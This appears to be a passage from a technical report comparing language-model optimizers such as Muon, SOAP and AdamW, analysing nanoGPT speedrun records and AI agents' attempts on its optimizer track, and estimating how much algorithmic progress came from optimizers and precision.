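Many papers compared new optimizers against a poorly tuned AdamW, with settings copied from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimizer could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW just because it had a better learning rate. Giving both optimizers the same settings doesn't solve this, because different optimizers can need different settings. For example, the best weight decay, which sets how strongly each step shrinks the weights toward zero, was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for the optimizer Lion.

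Tuning the baseline does not guarantee a fair comparison. The original experiments with Sophia, another optimizer, used a tuned learning rate for AdamW, but the software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best rate unusually low. With shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on models under 0.5 billion parameters.

Comparing optimizers before the learning rate has decayed can rank them wrongly, because the decay lowers the loss more for some optimizers than for others. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times during the decay, so an optimizer that leads halfway through a run can finish behind.

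Researchers often test optimizers by training models on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the 2022 Chinchilla study found best for a fixed amount of compute. Developers often train for much longer. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Muon was the best optimizer at up to 80 tokens per parameter, but SOAP and a similar method, Kron, overtook it at 160.

### A speedup that shrinks as models grow

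Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They adjusted one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They did this for six combinations of model size and training length, then retuned only the settings that mattered for six more. They used the trends to predict good settings for the largest model.

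To turn losses into speedups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results at each model size,

loss = a × D^(−b) + c,

and calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer.

The matrix-based optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters, and up to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell to about 1.1, and AdamW with Nesterov momentum did about as well. Average benchmark scores after 193 billion tokens were 67.0 with Muon and 67.2 with AdamW. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

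The evidence is weakest for the largest model, because its settings were predicted. Wen and colleagues checked the predictions with a full search only for AdamW. For Muon, they had concluded that only the learning rate needed to change with scale, so they used the same weight decay at every size.

### A second benchmark with different winners

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) also compared eleven methods, training 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU-hours. On their largest model, with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best, ahead of Muon and SOAP. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS reduces the noise in each gradient.

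Wen and colleagues think batch size explains much of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning on small models with batches of about 16,000 to 131,000 tokens, where gradients are noisy and extra averaging helps most. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, which favors Muon and SOAP. Semenov and colleagues' 720-million-parameter runs used batches of 1 million tokens, but Wen and colleagues point out that the learning rates in those runs were lower than the best ones in their own tests.

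The two benchmarks also gave different results for long runs. In small-batch tests on a 124-million-parameter model, Semenov and colleagues found that six methods beat AdamW after 1 billion tokens, led by a version of Muon. In longer runs, AdamW rose to second, behind AdEMAMix. Wen and colleagues found that the speedup from matrix-based methods grew with training length. Tuning may explain part of this difference, because Semenov and colleagues chose their settings on 2.1 billion tokens and reused them for longer runs. When they retuned for 16.8 billion tokens with larger batches, Muon and SOAP came closer to AdEMAMix.

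### A scaling law with one multiplier per optimizer

The shared-exponent law that Volkova and colleagues proposed adds two multipliers to the usual scaling law:

L = A ÷ (N × ρ_N)^α + B ÷ (D × ρ_D)^β + E

A, B, E and the exponents were fitted to AdamW's runs and kept fixed for the other optimizers. The multiplier ρ_N measures how much a new optimizer increases the effective size of the model, and ρ_D measures how much it increases the effective amount of training text. Both are 1 for AdamW. The runs covered 30 to 200 tokens per parameter, in two families of models trained on different text.

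| Optimizer | ρ_D, OLMo models | ρ_D, Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Scion (similar to Muon) | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 |

All the values of ρ_N were between 0.95 and 1.02, so nearly all of the gain is in data efficiency. If ρ_N is 1, AdamW needs ρ_D times as many tokens to reach the same loss, at any model size or run length. A different exponent β would make that ratio grow or shrink with D. A ρ_N slightly below 1 also makes the speedup shrink in long runs, because more tokens reduce the data term but not the small penalty in the parameter term.

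The formula assumes a constant gain, so its multipliers are not independent evidence that the gain is constant. The best evidence for that is still the formula's accuracy on the largest models, but on the OLMo models its error was about 20 times as large for Muon as for AdamW. Some of that gap is expected because the fit had five free parameters for AdamW and only two for Muon. Muon's multiplier also differs between the two families, so a speedup measured on one kind of model and text may not apply to another.

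### Weight decay and the case for lasting gains

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the speedup shrinks when developers scale the optimizer settings incorrectly. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model, then used rules to transfer the settings to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

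They used μP, a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate η to a network's width, which is the number of values that pass from layer to layer for each token. The rules aim to make each update change every layer's output by about the same amount in narrow and wide networks. For AdamW, this means η is proportional to 1 ÷ width, while for Muon's hidden layers η stays the same at every width.

This difference affects weight decay. At each step, the weights shrink by a fraction η × λ, where λ is the weight-decay setting. Qiu and colleagues found that this fraction should also fall in proportion to 1 ÷ width. A constant λ achieves this with AdamW, because η falls as width increases, but with Muon it makes the decay too strong in wide models. If the width triples, Muon's λ should fall to a third of its value.

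With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size. When Qiu and colleagues instead scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay as suits AdamW, its speedup on the largest model fell below 1.1 times. Poorly scaled hyperparameters probably explain much of the decline that Wen and colleagues saw, since they kept Muon's weight decay constant.

Another group's tuning results support this explanation. Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, searched for the best settings for each optimizer at four model sizes. Muon's best weight decay fell from 0.056 at 124 million parameters to 0.009 at 1.56 billion. AdamW's best value was 0.32 at the smaller size and 0.42 at the larger.

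It is still uncertain whether the speedups Qiu and colleagues measured hold for large models, because their widest model was only three times as wide as the narrowest and their main comparison used only 20 tokens per parameter. However, the batches had only about 131,000 tokens, so Qiu and colleagues expect a larger speedup at the batch sizes developers normally use.

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, also link the shrinking gains to constant weight decay. Their remedy, Hyperball, replaces weight decay by fixing the overall size of each weight matrix and each update. On models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% faster in tokens than baselines with weight decay. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reproduced the training behavior of a Hyperball-style optimizer by changing only Muon's learning-rate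 schedule, so some of the speedup may come from a better schedule.

### Trillions of tokens and very large batches

NVIDIA ran the largest of these comparisons. Khona and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters (about 3 billion used per token) on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion parameters (about 8 billion used per token) on 1 trillion tokens.

On the smaller model, Muon had a lower loss and fewer spikes than AdamW when both used batches of 25 million tokens. On the larger model, Muon with batches of 50 million tokens ended with a lower loss than AdamW with 25 million, even though it made only about half as many updates. That larger model scored higher on average with Muon than with AdamW on coding tests (63.5 against 59.0), but lower on math tests (80.8 against 84.0).

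These results do not fit the prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But that prediction was for dense models, and NVIDIA used far larger batches, which favor Muon. The study reports differences in loss, not token speedups, so it shows that Muon still has an advantage at this scale but not whether the speedup is closer to 1.1 or 1.4 times.

Muon might also do better than these runs suggest. Khona and colleagues scaled Muon's updates to match the typical size of AdamW's so that both could use the same learning rate. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect when model width changes. NVIDIA also used a weight decay of 0.1 for every model.

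The evidence that AdamW fails at large batch sizes is weaker than the evidence that Muon works at them. When Khona and colleagues doubled AdamW's batch size from 25 million to 50 million tokens, their 30-billion-parameter model trained worse. They adjusted the learning rate for the larger batch but not the settings for AdamW's running averages. Their tests at a batch size of about 100 million tokens compared only Muon and SOAP, on a different 30-billion-parameter model.

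The mixture-of-experts design also makes such batches easier to use. That model routes each token to 8 of its 128 experts, so if the tokens spread evenly, each expert processes only about 6 million of the 100 million. The attention layers and other shared parts still process the whole batch.

Muon also seems compatible with lower precision. Khona and colleagues trained both Nemotron models with Muon in MXFP8 for 1 trillion tokens and found only a small gap in loss compared with BF16.

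Yu and colleagues also saw AdamW fall behind at large batch sizes in a much smaller model, with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 2.49 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate for each batch size.

| Batch size (tokens) | AdamW loss | Muon loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 3.370 | 3.313 |
| 1 million | 3.465 | 3.323 |
| 2 million | 3.956 | 3.384 |

Batch size alone can therefore make Muon's advantage look modest or very large. A fair estimate of the compute saved would compare the optimizers at their own best batch sizes. AdamW with a batch size of 0.5 million tokens performs slightly better than Muon with 2 million, but Muon takes a quarter as many steps.

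### Token speedup and wall-clock speedup

Most of these comparisons count tokens or the operations in the forward and backward passes, but not the optimizer's computation. Wen and colleagues cite earlier reports that good software can keep this overhead below 10% per step. Yu and colleagues measured step times on eight H100 chips and introduced FOAM, a lighter version of SOAP. FOAM keeps only one of SOAP's two matrices of gradient statistics, the one for a layer's inputs, and replaces the average squared gradient for each weight with one number per row and one per column.

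The table shows their results for a 760-million-parameter model trained on 15.5 billion tokens. The last two columns are estimates. The compute speedup is estimated from the difference in final loss, using the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, and the net speedup is the compute speedup divided by the relative step time.

| Optimizer | Final loss | Relative step time | Hours to reach AdamW's final loss | Compute speedup | Net speedup |
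|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.847 | 1 | 10.55 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.806 | 1.15 | 11.12 | 1.34 | 1.16 |
| SOAP | 2.791 | 2.31 | 22.66 | 1.49 | 0.64 |
| FOAM | 2.796 | 1.17 | 10.53 | 1.44 | 1.23 |

Muon and FOAM save no time over AdamW by the measured times. But the new optimizers passed AdamW's final loss partway through a longer run, when their learning rates were still relatively high. A run planned to end at that point would have decayed its learning rate earlier and reached the loss sooner. The net speedups avoid this problem but depend on a general scaling law. That law matches this study reasonably well, since AdamW's losses fall with an exponent of about −0.046 between 124 and 760 million parameters, close to the law's −0.050.

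The percentage overhead falls as the chips process more tokens per step. Muon adds 0.22 seconds to AdamW's 1.45-second step and SOAP adds 1.89 seconds, and neither addition should grow much with batch size. If the same eight chips processed 4 million tokens per step instead of 0.5 million, the overhead would be about 2% for Muon and 16% for SOAP. Large runs can also divide the optimizer's work between chips. Muon and SOAP need complete matrices, so Khona and colleagues assign whole layers to different chips and send the updated weights during the next forward pass.

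Software can even change the ranking. Volkova and colleagues refitted their law for the OLMo models, using wall-clock time instead of tokens. SOAP now had the highest multiplier, 1.44, while Muon's was only 1.01. Muon's benefit appeared mainly as a 22% increase in effective model size. They warn that these values depend heavily on the hardware and the implementation.

Muon also stores the least optimizer data of the four methods. For the weight matrices of the 760-million-parameter model, it needs 2.6 GiB, compared with 5.3 GiB for AdamW, 11.9 GiB for FOAM and 23.7 GiB for SOAP. A developer could therefore prefer Muon even if SOAP needed fewer tokens.

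### What adoption shows

The best-known large model trained with Muon is Kimi K2 (2025), which has about a trillion parameters and used a variant called MuonClip. Wen and colleagues describe it as a notable exception, since most large models still used AdamW at the time. *Puro-2B* (2026) also describes a small model trained with Muon on RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards for under $5,090. It used Muon with Hyperball for most of its weight matrices and AdamW for the embeddings and other parts.

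Kimi K2 shows that a Muon variant can train a very large model, which small benchmarks cannot establish. Measuring how much compute Muon saved would require training a second Kimi K2 with a well-tuned AdamW. Developers may also choose Muon because it uses less memory or works with larger batches, even if the token speedup is small.

A lower pretraining loss may not lead to a better finished model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared models after fine-tuning, a later stage of training on more specific data. Muon did better when pretraining data was limited, but AdamW did better beyond a certain amount. The switch happened at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. If the pattern holds for the largest models, which often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, a speedup in pretraining loss would overstate Muon's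 value.

### How closely the best optimizers cluster

The table compares the studies that allow an estimate of the speedup. The figures for Yu and colleagues are compute speedups calculated from final losses, as in the previous table.

| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Tokens per parameter | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues (2025) | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 20 to 160 | up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 | up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
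| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | 20 | about 1.4 | about 1.4 |
| Volkova and colleagues, Llama | 50 million to 1.5 billion | 30 to 200 | 1.41 | 1.75 |
| Volkova and colleagues, OLMo | 50 million to 1.5 billion | 30 to 200 | 2.08 | 2.57 |
| Yu and colleagues | 124 million to 1.56 billion | 20 | 1.41, falling to 1.24 | 1.48, falling to 1.37 |

Muon's token speedup over a well-tuned AdamW seems most likely to be 1.1 to 1.4 at around a billion parameters, with the OLMo result as the main exception. It is still unclear whether the speedup shrinks as models grow. Yu and colleagues found that Muon's estimated speedup fell with size even when they retuned learning rate and weight decay at every size, but their search at 1.56 billion parameters was coarser.

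The leading matrix-based optimizers perform similarly. In the 760-million-parameter test, the losses of SOAP, FOAM, Muon and a Muon variant called AdaMuon were within 0.6% of each other, while AdamW's was 1.5% above Muon's. Khona and colleagues found only a slight edge for their improved version of SOAP over Muon. SOAP's advantage over Muon is small but seems real. At 1.56 billion parameters, SOAP's loss was 0.013 lower than Muon's, many times the variation between repeated runs. Under the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, that difference is equivalent to about 10% in compute. Based on the multipliers from Volkova and colleagues, SOAP's advantage over Muon is about 24% in tokens for both families of models.

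Measured in doublings, the speedup from AdamW to Muon is about 0.14 to 0.5, and the speedup from Muon to SOAP is at most another 0.14 to 0.3, before counting SOAP's slower steps. These figures suggest diminishing returns among matrix-based optimizers, but they are weak evidence of a limit for optimizers in general, because Muon, SOAP and Shampoo make very similar corrections to the gradient and would be expected to perform similarly. AdEMAMix instead improves on AdamW by keeping a longer memory of past gradients, so its gain could add to Muon's.

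## The nanoGPT speedrun as a test of diminishing returns

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Contributors publish the code behind each record, so readers can track how the size of the gains changed over more than two years. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) require it to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100 chips. Contestants can change almost anything except the text.

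The main track measures wall-clock time, which lower precision, faster software and better optimizers can all reduce. A separate optimizer track counts training steps. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, contestants on that track can change only the optimizer, its schedules, the initial weights and a few other settings. The time each step takes doesn't count, so the results are closer to a token speedup than to a saving in time.

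### Gains per record

The contest began in May 2024 with a 45-minute run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Jordan and colleagues list the first 41 records, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the later ones. The last column shows the average percentage by which each record cut the time.

| Records | Date of last record | Time before | Time after | Speedup | Average cut |
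|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–12 | November 2024 | 45 min | 5.03 min | 8.9× | 18% |
| 13–21 | January 2025 | 5.03 min | 2.93 min | 1.7× | 5.8% |
| 22–41 | October 2025 | 3.01 min | 2.35 min | 1.3× | 1.2% |
| 42–77 | March 2026 | 2.35 min | 86.1 s | 1.6× | 1.4% |
| 78–91 | 2026 | 86.1 s | 67.6 s | 1.3× | 1.7% |
| 92 | 2026 | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 1.7× | 41% |
| 93 | October 2026 | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 6.0× | 83% |

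Records 22 to 41 start from 3.01 minutes because the organizers changed the timing rules and updated the software after record 21.

The average gain per record fell steeply in the first year, then stopped falling. This measure is imperfect because some contributors bundle several changes and others submit one at a time. Measured over calendar time, progress slowed sharply in 2025 and then partly recovered. The contest produced 3.9 doublings of speed in its first eight months, 0.36 in the next nine and 0.71 in the five after that.

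Each doubling of the number of records cut the training time by 46% up to record 12 and by 36% from record 12 to record 41, which suggests diminishing returns. But the cut per doubling rose to 42% between records 41 and 77, and the next 14 records came at an even faster pace. The slowdown is real, since even a constant percentage cut per doubling means that each record adds less than the one before, but it isn't evidence of a limit on how far the time can fall.

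A short stretch of records can be misleading. Between late January and early July 2025, contributors cut the time by less than 2%, and three minutes could have looked like the limit. The record then fell by 20% in under three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind this fall, none of which saved more than about 4 seconds.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates that each further 1% improvement in speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Doubling the speed would take about 70 such improvements, which would cost about $175,000 if the cost of each stayed the same.

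### The jump to 6.7 seconds

Record 92 combined many changes, including FP8 in both passes of the feed-forward layers, a new set of optimizers and a large table of short token sequences. Record 93, by Brunborg, took the use of such tables much further. He used the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle during training, to record which tokens follow each sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that recur only a few times in that text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss is 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them. However, most of the overall gain comes from ordinary short phrases.

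This gain has little to do with optimizers or precision. The record run in October 2025 trained on 0.73 billion tokens, so Brunborg's table covers about 50 times as much text. Looking up a phrase takes much less compute than training on it. A large model that already trains on trillions of tokens might gain far less. Still, nobody could have predicted a sixfold speedup from the previous year's 1 to 2% gains.

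### Architecture, optimizer, software and precision

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to assign each record to one category, such as architecture, optimizer or systems. Architecture, which here includes activation functions and extra connections between layers, contributed most to the speedup. Gundlach also used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to estimate how many operations each record run performed. The number of operations fell almost as fast as training time, and everything other than this reduction, including lower precision and better use of the chips, accounted for a factor of only about 1.1 out of a total speedup of roughly 30.

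Gundlach calls the choice of categories subjective, though he checked a sample and found the labels fair. Each record also gets only one label, even if it combines several changes. Record 19 moved the output layer to FP8, shifted the model's output scores and changed the learning-rate schedule, but its whole 7.6% gain counts toward one category.

The factor of 1.1 looks low. Three records consisted only of upgrades to PyTorch, the software that runs the training, and their speedups multiply to 1.13. An upgrade should run the same operations faster, so Gundlach's figure can be right only if other changes made training use the chips less efficiently. Otherwise, his estimates overstate the fall in operations. The contest also started after many software improvements had already been made, since Karpathy's 2024 code was highly optimized.

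Lower precision accounts for a small share of the speedrun's gains, even on a generous count. Ten of the first 91 records mention BF16 or FP8. Crediting precision with everything those ten gained gives a combined speedup of 1.37x, less than a tenth of the total up to that point when measured in doublings. The four that changed only precision give a combined 1.07x. This is weak evidence about future gains, though, because the H100s used for the speedrun don't support four-bit arithmetic.

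The switch to Muon mattered more. *modded nanogpt remixed* trained the same tuned transformer in 10 minutes 15 seconds with Adam and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a 1.68x speedup. Most studies found smaller speedups, of 1.1x to 1.4x, at around a billion parameters. Later refinements to Muon gave much smaller gains. A new way to compute its orthogonalization cut the training time by 0.3%, and a variant called NorMuon cut it by 0.6%.

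The early gains were large partly because contributors could draw on techniques that had already been published. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by the origin of the main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Of the first 20 records, only the one that introduced Muon was based on an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. Much of the slowdown in 2025 may therefore have occurred because contributors had caught up with published work and progress depended more on new ideas.

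### AI agents on the optimizer track

The optimizer track is much younger. The first Muon baselines in its *Leaderboard* date from April 2026 and took 3,600 and 3,500 steps. Tuning brought Muon down to 3,250 steps, and by August a contributor had submitted a run of 2,600, though the organizers had not yet accepted it. Going from 3,500 to 2,600 steps is a 1.35x speedup, about a quarter of which, on a logarithmic scale, came from tuning the baseline.

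Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports how well AI agents did on the same task. The company tested 18 models in 153 autonomous runs, each on a machine with eight H200 chips. Each agent received the baseline training script and the rules, had no internet access, and chose its own experiments. To claim a record, it had to run its training recipe eight times with fixed random seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the contest's target. The tuned baseline took 3,290 steps under this test, 690 more than the human record.

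Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the results for each model, some of which appear here:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
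| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7% | 1.6 |

The agents changed how the optimizer corrects the gradient, set upper and lower limits on the size of weights and updates, kept the learning rate high for longer, and averaged the weights near the end of training. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. All the successful changes resembled published methods, and most models found similar ideas.

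The best agents differed from the others in how they tested and combined those ideas. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by revisiting a setting it had already tuned, after other parts of the recipe had changed. Kimi K3 removed two earlier improvements once a new form of normalization had made them useless. When single changes stopped helping, Claude Fable 5 paired changes that made the result worse individually but improved it together. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one run, or because of a bug in their own code.

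More exact orthogonalization seems to offer Muon no further gains, at least on this model. Muon's usual procedure leaves singular values between about 0.68 and 1.13. In one experiment, Kimi K3 found coefficients that brought them within 2% of 1, but the loss rose slightly, from 3.287 to 3.289.

Claude Fable 5's progress shows clear diminishing returns to effort. It saved 280 steps in its first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, when it progressed about a seventh as fast. But it was still improving late in the run, and its final recipe needed 17% fewer steps than a baseline that people had already tuned.

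The exact rankings are less reliable. Two runs with the same model and software typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the best of three or more runs. The human record was also set under the contest's own test, which is looser. If the record needed 40 more steps under the stricter test, as the baseline did, Claude Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap.

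In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect found that agents were good at searching over settings and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving. Those agents reached 2,930 steps. Claude Fable 5 beat that by a wide margin without access to the records, so known ideas allowed more improvement than the earlier agents could find. It is still unclear whether agents can come up with new ideas.

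### Overfitting and transfer to larger models

Hundreds of attempts at one target favor tricks that work only for that target. When gains are around 1%, tiny errors in the loss also matter. Records 22 to 25 probably all had an average loss of 3.281 instead of the target 3.28, most likely because of an unrelated change to the FP8 scaling of the output layer. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, a miss of 0.001 corresponds to about 0.6% of compute, while records 22, 23 and 24 each cut the time by only 0.4 to 0.8%. Other gains came only from fixing the contest's own code. For example, an AI agent discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months.

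Tests on larger models suggest that most of the early gains carry over. Jordan and colleagues scaled the 18 October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, for $233 instead of $576. This was a 2.5-fold reduction in cost, compared with a speedup of 3.4 to 3.8 times on the small model at that date. In January 2025 they adapted the recipe to a 350-million-parameter model with a target loss of 2.92. Training time fell from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a speedup of 11.9 times, while the small model's speedup had reached 15 times. In both cases, most but not all of the small model's gain carried over, measured on a logarithmic scale.

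Muon is the clearest example of a record-setting method that was later used to train large models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Karpathy also used many of the contest's improvements in nanochat, his project for training small chatbots. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that nanochat can now train a model that beats the original full-size GPT-2 for about $73, compared with the $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019, though cheaper chips and better data account for much of that difference.

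Other changes seem less likely to work at larger scale. Jordan and colleagues doubt that limits on the model's output scores, which gave record 18 its 4.8% gain, will do so. An April 2025 record on the 350-million-parameter track dropped the FP8 output layer, but it also changed Muon and the limit on output scores. Both scaling tests used recipes from before February 2025, so they are weak evidence about the dozens of small gains since then.

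## How much past progress came from optimizers and precision

Better optimizers explain only a small part of past growth in algorithmic efficiency, which is the yearly fall in the training operations needed to reach a fixed capability or loss. Lower precision explains almost none of it, because the usual estimates count only the number of operations. The two main estimates are that efficiency grew about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023 and about sixfold a year for newer models. Neither separates optimizers from other improvements.

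### Rates of 3, 6 and 60 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the test losses of about 230 language models, along with their sizes, training tokens and publication dates. They took the usual scaling law and let each parameter and token count for more in later years:

N_eff = N × e^(a × years) and D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

If a newer model reaches the same loss with fewer parameters or less text, the fitted growth rates a and b go up. Their sum is the growth rate of compute efficiency. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so compute efficiency grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3.

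Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of 22,000 times, although the data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. The estimate uses publication date as a proxy for all kinds of progress, including better training text. Compute also grew steadily over the same years, so the effect of new methods is hard to separate from the effect of scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, then assumed that

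capability = k × ln(training operations) + b.

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, since the models within a family share a training recipe. k averaged 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 to the capability score. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

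That figure depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give 4 times a year, the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The method also assumes that an improvement saves the same share of compute at every scale.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it drew a line through each model that reached that level with less compute than any before it. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by about 60 on a weighted average of the lines.

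This estimate measures how quickly models catch up with a capability that some model already has. A later model can learn from an earlier one's output (distillation), and the estimate does not count the compute that went into the earlier model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from with 3% of the training compute. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to distill from, so a catch-up rate does not show how far better methods alone would advance the frontier.

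In the same article Ho, who was first author on both earlier estimates, puts overall progress, including post-training, at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He also doubts that new algorithms explain it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10 times a year, the later recipe would be about a million times as efficient, but the two models do not look that different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from a few older inventions that became more valuable as developers used more compute.

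### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested individual inventions. They began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. They tried several learning rates for each version.

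| Improvement | Compute saved at the same loss |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |
| AdamW instead of Adam | negligible |

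These savings overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule together, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one, whereas multiplying the gains from reverting each separately gives 3.55. They suggest that parts from the same period work better together, so putting one old part into a modern model does more harm than that part did in its original setting.

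Together, their changes, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave the factor of 7.9 mentioned at the start of the report. Published estimates for three things they did not test are a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, about 3 for data and 1.6 for tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives a small-scale total of 76. The 2024 estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times as large.

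### Two changes that account for 88%

Scale-dependent gains, whose size changes with the amount of training compute, could account for most of that gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. After they subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9, the remaining loss fell as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. With those exponents, the transformer's compute advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the higher of the two loss levels they compared, and 29 times as much to reach the lower one.

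The other scale-dependent gain came from balancing model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. The two rules give similar results in small runs but diverge in large ones.

Extrapolated to a typical large run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² operations, the gains are:

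| Source | Gain | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla balancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The first two rows make up the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent changes. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. They think the gap could come from better data, tokenizers, many small inventions or an error in the exponents.

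The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude to reach the target. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. The Chinchilla gain is calculated on the assumption that developers had been following the earlier rule. The two changes still account for most of the gain in all these tests, so the ranking is more reliable than the total.

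The study also shows that the measured growth in efficiency depends on which model is the baseline. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts models without inventing anything new, the models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, a growth rate of zero.

### The optimizer's share

AdamW's 1.67-fold advantage over SGD equals 0.74 doublings. A 22,000-fold gain is 14.4 doublings, so switching to AdamW would explain about 5% of it. Without that switch, the average gain from 2014 to 2023 would have been 2.9-fold a year instead of 3.0-fold.

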